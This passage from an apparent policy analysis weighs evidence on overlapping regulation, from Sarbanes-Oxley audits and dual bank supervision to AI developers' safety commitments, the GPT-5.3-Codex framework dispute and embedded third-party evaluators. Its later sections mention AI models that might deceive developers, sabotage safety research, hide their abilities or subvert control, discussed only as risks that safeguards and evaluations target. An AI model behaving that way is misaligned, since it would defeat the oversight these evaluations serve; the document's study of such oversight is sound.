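Panels about overlapping rules are also unlikely to reveal many gaps. A company has good reason to tell GAO about a report it has to file twice, but not about a dangerous practice that no regulator has noticed. A few participants in May 2025 did mention gaps, which they attributed partly to regulators' limited understanding of particular industries. Incident records would be a better place to look for gaps.

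AI may also make the estimates of staff time out of date. Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, argues that AI-driven compliance makes fixing inefficient cyber rules less important than ever. This is plausible when compliance means copying the same facts into several forms. But software can't make two incompatible settings compatible, and if it copies a wrong list of accounts into four reports, all four will be wrong.

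### Organisations with several AI frameworks

GAO's studies cover cybersecurity, so they can't show how organisations divide the work of following several AI frameworks. A common set of controls should still help with requirements that resemble ordinary security, such as limits on who can copy model weights.

Requirements for testing models would be harder to combine. Two frameworks might both require tests for dangerous capabilities but differ on which capabilities count as dangerous and how well a model must perform before it needs stronger safeguards. An organisation can adopt the lowest limit on failed log-ons, but there is no obvious strictest standard for "adequate" testing. The work may also cross departments, with researchers running the tests, security staff protecting the weights and lawyers deciding whether to report an incident. Unless the control set names one person to bring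 the results together, each department might assume that another is responsible.

Surveys of AI framework adoption could easily mislead, because a company that says it "uses" NIST's AI framework may have read it once, matched its policies to it, or changed how it tests every model. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to verify but covers only the management process. A useful survey would ask companies which controls they added because of each framework, who carries out those controls, and which requests for evidence they could answer with an existing record.

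It also matters who pays for the survey, because a company that sells compliance software benefits if its customers think that frameworks overlap a great deal and are hopeless to manage by hand. The same problem exists in security. On the day that GAO published its count, BreachRx, a cyber incident response company, published its own report on overlapping incident-reporting duties, as CyberScoop noted. A vendor's survey can still be sound if the vendor publishes the questions, explains how it found respondents and reports how many declined to answer. Without those details, a high figure for duplicated work may mostly reflect the problems of the vendor's own customers.

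## Outcomes after financial and security controls were imposed

Security staff can say how much time overlapping rules take, but not whether the rules prevent harm. Researchers test this by comparing accounting errors, bank failures or data breaches at organisations that had to follow a set of rules and at similar organisations that didn't.

Most of these studies test whether having a control regime is better than having none. Far fewer test whether an additional regime helps an organisation that already follows one, although that would be more useful to an AI developer facing its fourth framework.

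### Did section 404 improve company accounts?

The best-studied regime is Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires managers of listed companies to assess their financial controls every year. Company accounts seem to have become more reliable after the act passed in 2002, but *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of the research, found only weak evidence that the act was the cause. The accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom that led to the act could also have made auditors and investors more careful.

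A size threshold in the rules allows a better comparison. Companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares could delay compliance. Those just below the threshold were probably much like those just above it, which had to comply at once. *The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared the two groups and found that the rules led companies to report their earnings more conservatively, which suggests that managers had less room to overstate results. But compliance was also costly, and on balance it reduced the market value of small companies.

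Companies can bias this kind of comparison by deliberately staying below the threshold. If badly run companies are the most eager to avoid an audit, they will cluster just below $75 million and make the rules look more effective than they are. Researchers can reduce the problem by sorting companies by the size they were before the rules were announced. Even then, the result applies mainly to companies near the threshold, because a company a hundred times larger can spread the cost over far more sales.

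### How often companies gave a warning

Section 404 reports are also meant to warn investors about material weaknesses, which are flaws in financial controls serious enough that a major misstatement could go undetected. In *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2011) studied companies that had material weaknesses when they published accounts that they later corrected. Only 32.4% of these companies reported a weakness at the time. The others reported that their controls were effective, and their auditors agreed.

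Later samples gave similar results. The American Accounting Association describes a study by Rice, Weber and Wu of 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. Only 134 of them (20%) had reported material weaknesses before restating. Another 314 acknowledged weak controls in hindsight. Among the companies that acknowledged weaknesses either before or after restating, 30% had given a warning. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) cites 2023 research in which auditors had given an early warning at 34% of restating companies.

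Section 404 may miss fewer than two-thirds of all weaknesses, because these figures cover only companies that restated, and a company that finds a weakness and fixes it in time doesn't have to restate. Suppose 100 companies each have a weakness, and their reports identify 60 of them. Fifty of those 60 companies fix the problem, and the remaining 50 of the original 100 all restate. Only 10 of the 50 that restate had reported a weakness, so a study of restatements would find a detection rate of 20%, even though the reports had identified 60% of the weaknesses.

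The number of reported weaknesses is also hard to interpret. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing listed companies. In its *Statement on the Adoption of a Revised Auditing Standard on Internal Control*, a board member noted that 16.9% of companies reported material weaknesses in the first year of the rules, 10.5% in the second and 5.4% in the third. The board member credited companies with finding and fixing their problems.

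But the numbers would also fall if companies became less willing to report problems. Rice and Weber found that the share of restating companies that had given a warning declined over time, which suggests that this explains at least part of the fall. If companies in general reported only a third of their weaknesses, a reported rate of 5.4% would mean that about 16% of them had one. This estimate is rough because companies that restate may be unusually bad at reporting.

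Companies were less likely to report an existing weakness in their controls if they needed to raise money, were larger, or paid their auditors more for other services. Rice, Weber and Wu found that companies that had reported weaknesses before restating their accounts faced more lawsuits and management turnover than those that hadn't. An AI law that relies on developers to disclose their own failures could run into the same problem if developers that disclose face worse consequences than those that don't.

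### From exhaustive testing to testing by risk

Auditors first tested controls under the PCAOB's Auditing Standard No. 2, adopted in 2004. Many companies considered the standard excessive, and Palmrose (2010), a former official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), calls the effort to correct the problems a "saga". In 2007 the PCAOB replaced it with Auditing Standard No. 5, which removed procedures the PCAOB considered unnecessary.

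Under the newer standard, auditors start with the accounts as a whole, work out where a serious error or fraud is most likely, and concentrate their testing there. At a software company, for example, an auditor might spend less time on petty cash and more on whether managers record sales too early. Auditors can also rely more on other people's work, which saves time but makes the audit less independent.

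Easing the requirements seems to have reduced costs. *Audit fee trends from 2000 to 2014* found that fees, adjusted for inflation and auditors' wages, rose after Sarbanes-Oxley and the 2004 standard and fell after the requirements were eased. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2009) reports an SEC survey of small companies that had voluntarily paid for an outside audit of their controls. Their average cost of complying with section 404 fell from about $769,000 to $690,000, or 10%. Companies that volunteer for an audit may not be typical, so other small companies might have saved more or less.

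Audit fees also changed. Doogar, Sivadasan and Solomon (2010), in *The Regulation of Public Company Auditing*, found that fees matched clients' fraud risk under the newer standard but not under the older one. Low-risk clients paid less under the newer standard, and high-risk clients paid more. This suggests that auditors shifted their effort to high-risk clients, but fees alone don't establish whether they found more problems there.

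*Do SOX 404 Control Audits and Management Assessments Improve Overall Internal Control System Quality?* (Schroeder and Shepardson, 2016) judges the effect on companies' internal controls by the quality of their later quarterly accounts. Auditors don't audit quarterly accounts, but they can correct errors in annual accounts even if a company's controls are bad, which makes annual accounts a poor guide to those controls.

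By this measure, outside audits of controls helped at first, but after the 2007 change, control quality deteriorated at companies that had them compared with companies that didn't. The PCAOB also disclosed in 2013 that 15% of the control audits it had inspected were ineffective.

We can't be sure that the new standard caused the decline. *The Impact of PCAOB Auditing Standard No. 5, the PCAOB Inspection Regime* (2020) points out that the standard took effect in November 2007, just as the PCAOB was making its inspections stricter and shortly before a deep recession put pressure on audit firms. The evidence that risk-based testing saved money is therefore stronger than the evidence that it weakened controls. But studies of section 404 from before and after 2007 cover what are to some extent two different regimes, so averaging their results would not give an accurate picture of either one.

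### What the outside audit adds

Managers assess the controls at every listed company, but only larger companies also need an auditor's opinion, so researchers can study the effect of that additional check.

GAO estimated the cost from 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023, usually because they had grown. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Some had started paying for extra work the year before, when fees rose by a median of $80,000. In a separate comparison that adjusted for revenue, companies with the outside audit paid 19% more in audit fees than exempt ones. GAO warned that its sample doesn't represent all listed companies.

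The total cost of the audit exceeds the fees because companies' own staff also spend time on it. One biotechnology company expected that losing its exemption would raise its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. Allen (2025) told a congressional subcommittee that the outside audit may also reduce young companies' investment in innovation and the results of that investment.

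These costs may have been higher in the early years. GAO cites an estimate that companies first required to have the outside audit between 2004 and 2007 saw their audit fees rise more than 50% that year. Fees at companies that already had the audit rose about 8% over the same period. The difference from GAO's 13% fits the evidence that the 2007 standard made audits cheaper, although the two samples may not be comparable.

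The benefit is harder to measure. An average of 2.5% of the small exempt companies made a material restatement each year between 2014 and 2016, compared with 2.7% of the next larger group, which had the outside audit. The rate was 1.5% at the largest companies, which also had the audit, and 4% at "emerging growth companies", a mostly younger group that is exempt for up to five years.

The groups differ in age, size and complexity, so it is not safe to conclude from the first two figures that the audit does nothing, or from the last two that it prevents most errors. A restatement also requires somebody to notice the error, so an exempt company with few outsiders checking its accounts might make more errors and restate fewer of them.

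In 2011 the SEC's staff considered extending the exemption to mid-size companies and recommended against it, because they had found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of investor protection (Insurance Journal, 2011). That put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove the audit. If the staff had instead required evidence that the audit was worth its cost, they might have had trouble finding that too.

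### Banks that had control rules before Sarbanes-Oxley

A decade earlier, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act (FDICIA) of 1991 had imposed similar rules on many American banks. Managers of banks with at least $500 million in assets had to report on their financial controls, and an outside accountant had to check the report. *How Does Internal Control Regulation Affect Financial Reporting?* (Altamuro and Beatty, 2009) compared these banks with smaller, exempt ones over the seven years before the law and the seven years after it.

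One study found that at banks that had to follow the rules, loan-loss provisions, the money a bank sets aside for loans it doesn't expect customers to repay, became a better guide to the loans the bank later wrote off. Earnings also became a better guide to future earnings and cash flows. But the banks' accounts became less conservative, probably because the banks had held large reserves without much evidence that they needed them. Whether the accounts improved therefore depends on whether one prefers accuracy or caution.

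The improvements were larger in the first three quarters of the year than in the fourth, when outside auditors are examining the annual accounts. Altamuro and Beatty had expected this, because auditors' presence might partly substitute for good internal controls. The new controls still helped when another check was present, but they helped less, which is one of the few findings here about overlap.

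Other researchers questioned whether the control rules caused the improvements. Dahl and Jenson (2016), in *The Reach and Effectiveness of FDICIA*, note that earlier studies of the law had been criticised for their methods. One critique came from Ryan LaFond and Haifeng You, whose work was summarised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010). They argued that larger banks may have improved because regulators, who considered small banks less important to the financial system, enforced the whole law more strictly on larger ones.

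LaFond and You also looked at the two groups of banks separately. The improvement in loan-loss provisions came mainly from banks that followed the rules. But earnings persistence appeared to improve only because it fell at the exempt banks and did not change at the others.

The original study's method can hide this. Suppose a score for earnings stays at 60 in the regulated group and falls from 60 to 50 in the exempt group. Subtracting one change from the other gives a benefit of 10 points, even though the regulated group did not improve. That benefit is real if the regulated banks would also have declined without the rules, but not if something unrelated to the rules hurt only the exempt banks.

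Both studies examine the introduction of the 1991 rules, so they mostly show the effect of a first set of control rules. The introduction of section 404 would be a better test of adding another set. Researchers could compare listed banks that already followed FDICIA with similar companies that had no earlier control rules. If section 404 merely duplicated FDICIA, the banks' accounts should have improved less than the other companies' accounts. They may well still have improved somewhat, because section 404 required companies to disclose their material weaknesses, while FDICIA had left that disclosure voluntary.

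In 2005 regulators raised the asset threshold for the FDICIA control rules from $500 million to $1 billion, so some banks no longer needed outside assurance of their controls. According to *Unintended consequences of the increased asset threshold for FDICIA internal controls*, government supervisors then spent more days on targeted examinations of those banks. The banks then reported more problem loans and recognised their expected losses sooner, with no sign that their operations had got worse.

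The supervisors seem to have relied on the accountants and become stricter when they no longer could. This roughly fits Ting's model of government agencies, in which each agency does less because it expects another to do the work. Together, the two checks at these banks had therefore provided less protection than the sum of their separate effects.

### Why one can't simply compare banks by supervisor

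Banks offer another way to study overlap, because a state and a federal agency often supervise the same bank. But an American bank can choose its supervisors by choosing which licence to hold, so simple comparisons are misleading.

Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to a different federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, in 2007. Its previous supervisors had been looking more closely at how it valued property and had criticised a risky type of mortgage. If a researcher later found that companies under the Office of Thrift Supervision had lost more money than others, some of the losses might be due to lax supervision, but others would have happened anyway, because companies with risky loans had moved there.

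This is selection bias. It arises whenever organisations that choose a regime, or are chosen for it, already differ from the rest:

observed difference = effect of the regime + difference that would exist without it

A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same misleading total. Researchers need cases where something other than an organisation's quality determines which regime it gets.

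*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used the timetable for bank examinations to compare state and federal supervisors. Since the mid-1990s, many state-licensed banks have alternated between state and federal examinations, usually 12 or 18 months apart. The timetable doesn't depend on how well a bank is doing, so on average both supervisors should find it in equally good condition. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) used the same rotation to study the 2008 financial crisis and reported a test that supports treating the assignment of examiners as almost random.

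### Two supervisors with the same rules

State and federal supervisors both rate banks on the CAMELS scale, from 1 for the soundest to 5 for the weakest. The rating covers a bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, access to cash and sensitivity to market risk. Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. The table shows who was responsible for the changes.

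| Change in a bank's rating | Made by federal supervisors | Made by state supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Federal supervisors were stricter on all six parts of the rating, and the difference was largest for management, which is probably the hardest to judge objectively. The average difference was about a third of the standard deviation of a single bank's rating over time. Banks held more capital, acknowledged more bad loans and reported lower profits under federal supervision, but their lending grew at the same rate.

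Some banks prepared for federal examiners by adjusting their figures in the two quarters before the examination, so the difference between the supervisors may be larger than the ratings show.

Federal and state bank supervisors could also undo each other's work. Federal examiners tended to downgrade a bank, and state examiners then tended to upgrade it at the next examination, so the average rating alternately fell and rose. Landau's argument for redundancy doesn't account for this, because it assumes that a second check can only add to what the first one catches.

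Agarwal and colleagues doubted that this was a sensible division of labour, with quick state examinations filling the time between thorough federal ones, because a quick check would not normally reverse the findings of a thorough one. State supervisors also became more lenient in bad times, when banks most needed attention. A one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment widened the gap between state and federal supervisors by about 50%. States that spent more of their budget on training examiners were closer to the federal standard, and there was no good evidence that corruption explained the difference.

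A stricter rating isn't necessarily more accurate. The evidence that leniency does harm is suggestive, but weaker than the evidence that leniency exists. States with more bank failures had larger gaps between the supervisors' ratings, but a weak local economy could cause both. Banks with a larger gap were also more likely to become "problem banks" later. That result is partly circular, because a problem bank is one that supervisors have rated 4 or 5. The analysis controls for a bank's past ratings, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

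Disagreement between supervisors can also delay action. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $300 billion in assets, failed in 2008. According to a congressional investigation that Agarwal and colleagues cite, the failure was largely due to delays in correcting the bank's problems while its two federal supervisors took inconsistent positions.

### From two examinations to one

The rotation also tests overlap more directly. Before it began, a state-licensed bank typically had both supervisors at the same time. To reduce this burden, Congress passed a law in 1994 that encouraged federal agencies to accept state examinations in place of their own. Each bank then had one supervisor at a time.

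Agarwal and colleagues followed banks for two years before and two years after the change, and compared each with a similar bank whose supervision had stayed much the same. After the change, the state-licensed banks had lower expenses and slightly higher profits, as Congress had hoped. But they received more favourable ratings, held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans. Since the earlier comparison had shown that banks acknowledge fewer bad loans under lenient supervisors, the lower number of reported bad loans probably reflects weaker supervision more than better lending.

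Removing the overlap therefore saved money and made supervision more lenient. But this doesn't prove that two examinations are better than one. The researchers assumed that the stricter supervisor's view prevailed when both supervisors examined a bank together. If so, the banks were supervised less closely because the federal examiners came half as often, and an annual federal examination without the state might have worked as well as the old system.

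The result is stronger evidence against replacing a strict check with a lenient one than against removing duplicate checks. An AI regulator that accepts another authority's audit to save a developer work would risk relying on a more lenient check. Sharing the same rules would not remove that risk, because the state and federal bank supervisors already followed the same rules and still differed in strictness.

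### Hospitals that invested before and after a breach

Research on security is more often subject to selection bias, because few security rules have a timetable or size threshold that researchers can use for comparison. Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* describes a study with Juhee Kwon of 2,386 American hospitals over five years. Hospitals that invested in security before a breach had fewer later failures than those that invested in response to one, and the early investments were more cost-effective.

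Kwon and Johnson used a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate how much different factors raised or lowered the rate of security failures. They found that outside pressure reduced the benefit of investing early, and concluded that voluntary investments have more effect than involuntary ones.

This fits the theories of box-ticking, since a hospital that buys a product to satisfy a regulator may not use it well. But selection bias would also produce this result. A hospital that spends money on security before anything goes wrong probably has careful managers, who may also train staff and install updates promptly. And if regulators put most pressure on hospitals with poor security, mandated investments will appear less effective even if they work equally well.

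In *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution*, the security consultancy Kroll reports that research by the same researchers found that complying with rules such as HIPAA, the American law on health data, improved protection among the worst hospitals. Organisations that kept and regularly updated a security plan got far more from their investments. A first set of rules may therefore help organisations that do very little about security, while another set may add less at those that already manage it well. Kroll sells security services, so it has an interest in telling hospitals that compliance isn't enough.

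### How many companies comply fully with the card standard

A rule can't do much if companies don't follow it. The share of organisations in full compliance with PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, fell from 43.4% in 2020 to 32.4% in 2022 and 14.3% in 2023, according to figures from the telecommunications company Verizon reported in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025). Park and Hastings consider the last drop temporary, because organisations were preparing for a new version of the standard.

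These figures may look worse than they are, because an organisation that misses a single control isn't fully compliant. PCI DSS has 12 main requirements. If 91% of organisations met each one and failures were independent, only about 32% (0.91^12) would meet all 12. But failures probably cluster at badly run organisations, so the average organisation that falls short may miss several requirements. The full-compliance rate alone can't show whether there are many minor lapses or widespread neglect.

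The rate could also be too optimistic, since scanning services certified an online shop that researchers had deliberately made insecure.

Park and Hastings argue that compliance is low because enforcement is weak. A merchant's own bank usually monitors compliance and may not want to lose a customer by imposing penalties. This explanation is plausible, but their comparison with three other regimes doesn't support it, because the "success rates" measure different things.

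| Regime | Reported success rate | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | 32% | Share of organisations in full compliance in 2022 |
| HIPAA | 92% | A score based on the number of penalties |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 87% | A score based on the number of penalties |
| NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive | 70% | Share of EU countries expected to have written the directive into national law by the end of 2025 |

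For HIPAA and GDPR, they calculated

success rate = 1 − (penalties / organisations) × 10,000

In 2022 there were about 22 HIPAA penalties among an estimated 2.5 to 3 million organisations, which gives a compliance score of about 92%. The score would be 100% if the regulator never penalised anyone. With 2.5 million organisations, 250 penalties would reduce it to zero, even if every other organisation complied. Because stricter enforcement lowers the score, it cannot be used to test whether strict enforcement improves compliance.

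### Security certificates

The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that an organisation has basic protections, such as firewalls and up-to-date software. The government has publicised a finding that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. The scheme may well work, because its controls block many common attacks, but the figure alone can't show how much of the difference is due to certification.

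Suppose that careful organisations make one claim per 100 policies, careless ones make ten, and the certificate has no effect. If only careful organisations apply for it, and 80% of the organisations without it are careless, the certified group will make one claim per 100 policies and the uncertified group 8.2. The certified group's claim rate would be 88% lower solely because of which organisations applied.

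Comparisons of companies with and without ISO/IEC 27001 certificates also suffer from selection bias, since companies decide for themselves whether to seek certification. They also decide which parts of the business the certificate covers. A breach at an office outside that scope counts against a certified company but is weak evidence about the standard. And because customers often insist on a certificate, certified companies may be larger and hold more valuable data, which would make them more attractive targets. Selection bias could therefore make ISO/IEC 27001 look more or less effective than it is.

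A fairer test would follow the same companies before and after certification and compare them with applicants whose audits happened to come later. To measure the value of an additional framework, researchers could limit this comparison to companies that already had a SOC 2 report and count the breaches that began within the scope of both frameworks.

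## Whether AI developers kept their commitments

It is too early to measure how most AI rules affect harm, but researchers can check whether developers did what they promised. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on subjects such as testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and reporting on safety. Apple joined in July 2024.

### The promises to the White House

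Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it. They looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%) and Apple lowest (13%).

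Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got full marks. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the higher figure can't be right. With three questions worth one point each, the 16 companies could have scored 48 points in total. The five that scored above zero got at most two points each, which makes the highest possible average 10 out of 48, or 21%.

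Wang and colleagues gave a point only if they found a public document showing that the company had kept its promise, and seven of the eight commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. A company that protected its model weights very well but kept the details secret would therefore score zero, the same as one that left them unprotected. Secrecy only partly excuses the low scores, though, because for each of the three questions, at least one company had published enough to earn the point. Some of the low scorers also develop few models of their own, so the commitment didn't suit them well.

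High scores can mislead too. The average for watermarking and similar ways to label AI-made content was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but these reports also help promote the models. A company earned its point for testing a model even if it would have run the same tests without a commitment to the White House.

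The scores also depend on judgement. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (76%), then settled the rest by discussion. About half the final answers were "yes", so they would have agreed on about half by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.5, compared with 0.85 for people who compared pairs of requirements in the mapping studies. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. For example, it is unclear what a company must do to "advance privacy".

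The G7's code of conduct for AI developers and US government guidance also call for weight security, and eleven of the twelve company policies that METR compared include it. But nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their promise to the White House. Another document with the same request would probably not have changed the eleven zeros unless it also required companies to show someone their evidence.

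### Late and missing frameworks after Seoul

According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 each agreed to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. They had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish the details.

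Most of the original 16 signatories missed some part of the commitments, according to the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. Its February 2025 press release, carried in Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), names Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among them. By December 2025, Meta and xAI had published policies, but METR still listed Mistral AI as a signatory without one. At that point, 12 companies had published a policy and 20 had signed the commitments.

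Publishing a policy fulfills only part of a company's commitment. None of the twelve policies specifies how much risk the company will accept, so outsiders can't easily tell when it would have to call a risk intolerable.

Companies can also change their policies, and METR's list showed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had already done so. Updates are often sensible, because developers learn more about their models, but a company can also avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it first. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards. That commitment was close to what the company had signed in Seoul, so its current policy appears weaker than its promise to the two host governments. A tally of broken promises would not include this change, because Anthropic made it openly and before anyone had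 shown that the old text required a pause.

### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

The clearest accusation that a developer broke its own framework concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework bars OpenAI from releasing a model with this rating until safeguards are in place. In the model's documentation, however, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold and was applying the rating as a precaution.

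OpenAI took measures against misuse, including automated monitoring and a scheme that reserves advanced capabilities for trusted users. The dispute was about separate safeguards meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required these safeguards for any model with high cybersecurity risk and that OpenAI had released this model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). If so, OpenAI would have broken California's SB 53 as well as its own framework.

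OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had found no such autonomy in the model, based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts.

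OpenAI therefore had to be right about both what its framework meant and what its model could do. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disputed OpenAI's reading of the framework and said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had this ability, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

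The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Without a public decision, other developers can't tell which reading of such a clause the state would accept.

OpenAI's framework covered the danger and state law made the framework binding, so no rule was missing. If OpenAI's account is correct, the fault was in the framework's wording, which the company had time to fix. When it released an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI wrote that it expected models to cross the high cybersecurity threshold in the near future. But better wording would have settled only part of the argument, because OpenAI would still have needed a reliable way to measure autonomy. Another framework with the same condition would have had the same problem.

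Stricter enforcement would have a limited effect. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't lie about it. If OpenAI had clarified its framework a week before the release, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case against the same model with the same safeguards.

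A fine could also discourage caution. OpenAI gave the model a high rating as a precaution, without proof that it deserved one, and that rating exposed the company to the accusation. If OpenAI were fined, another developer in the same position might wait for proof before giving a high rating. Fines gave American power companies a similar reason to avoid looking for weaknesses.

### Two versions of one risk report

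Another dispute, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, became public only because outsiders had seen a private document. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering the speed-up and gave METR a fuller version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it below a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but a speed-up of more than 2 still seemed plausible to it. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

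In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The numbers are too uncertain to settle a disagreement between 1.97 and 2. In an assessment published alongside this review, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of capabilities were growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). How fast the models improve isn't quite the same as how much AI contributes to the research, but the estimate gives an idea of the likely error. A number is still useful when nobody can measure it precisely, because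 outsiders can see how close a company is to it and argue about the calculation. They could do much less with the vaguer wording in Google DeepMind's policy.

Private access had already made a difference earlier in the year. In its review of the same part of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its argument that the risk was low. METR then issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it described. A reviewer with only the published text would have found it much harder to achieve this.

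### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to remove some information.

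OpenAI followed in November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. The other two, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published some of their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further details from Apollo Research.

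The table compares those terms with the ones for METR's first assessment at Anthropic, which began before the October announcement.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much AI speeds up AI research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
| Length | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
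| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits on publishing | None stated in the redaction summary | Nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
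| What the evaluator may always disclose | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public can't check the reasoning behind that conclusion, because METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern if one worries about the pace of AI. METR took no payment for the work apart from free use of Anthropic's models, which makes its conclusion easier to accept.

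Transluce's terms leave a larger gap. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full report, but if Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its developers, it can't tell the public. Developers often use their newest models internally first, so findings about unreleased models may matter most.

Redactions can also hide how a company responds to advice. METR (2025) recommended that OpenAI set clear criteria for the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. When METR wrote about the company's response, it compared a published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because the draft was confidential, but METR kept its conclusions. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex a few months later was about an unclear condition in the same framework.

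On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic by giving embedded evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's November agreements fall short of this, and Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI instead presented the agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz considers that claim plausible. Overlapping commitments can therefore cause problems beyond extra paperwork, because a company can keep the looser one and say little about the stricter one.

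Having four evaluators at OpenAI could provide useful redundancy. Apollo Research and METR will both look for signs that training produced models that work against their developers, and one may notice what the other misses. But OpenAI controls what they see. Transluce, for example, can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If the company's records omit an incident, all four could miss it, even if their methods differ.

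Another weakness is that developers may pay their own evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Financial audits offer some reason for caution, since companies that paid their auditors more for other services were less likely to report weaknesses in their controls.

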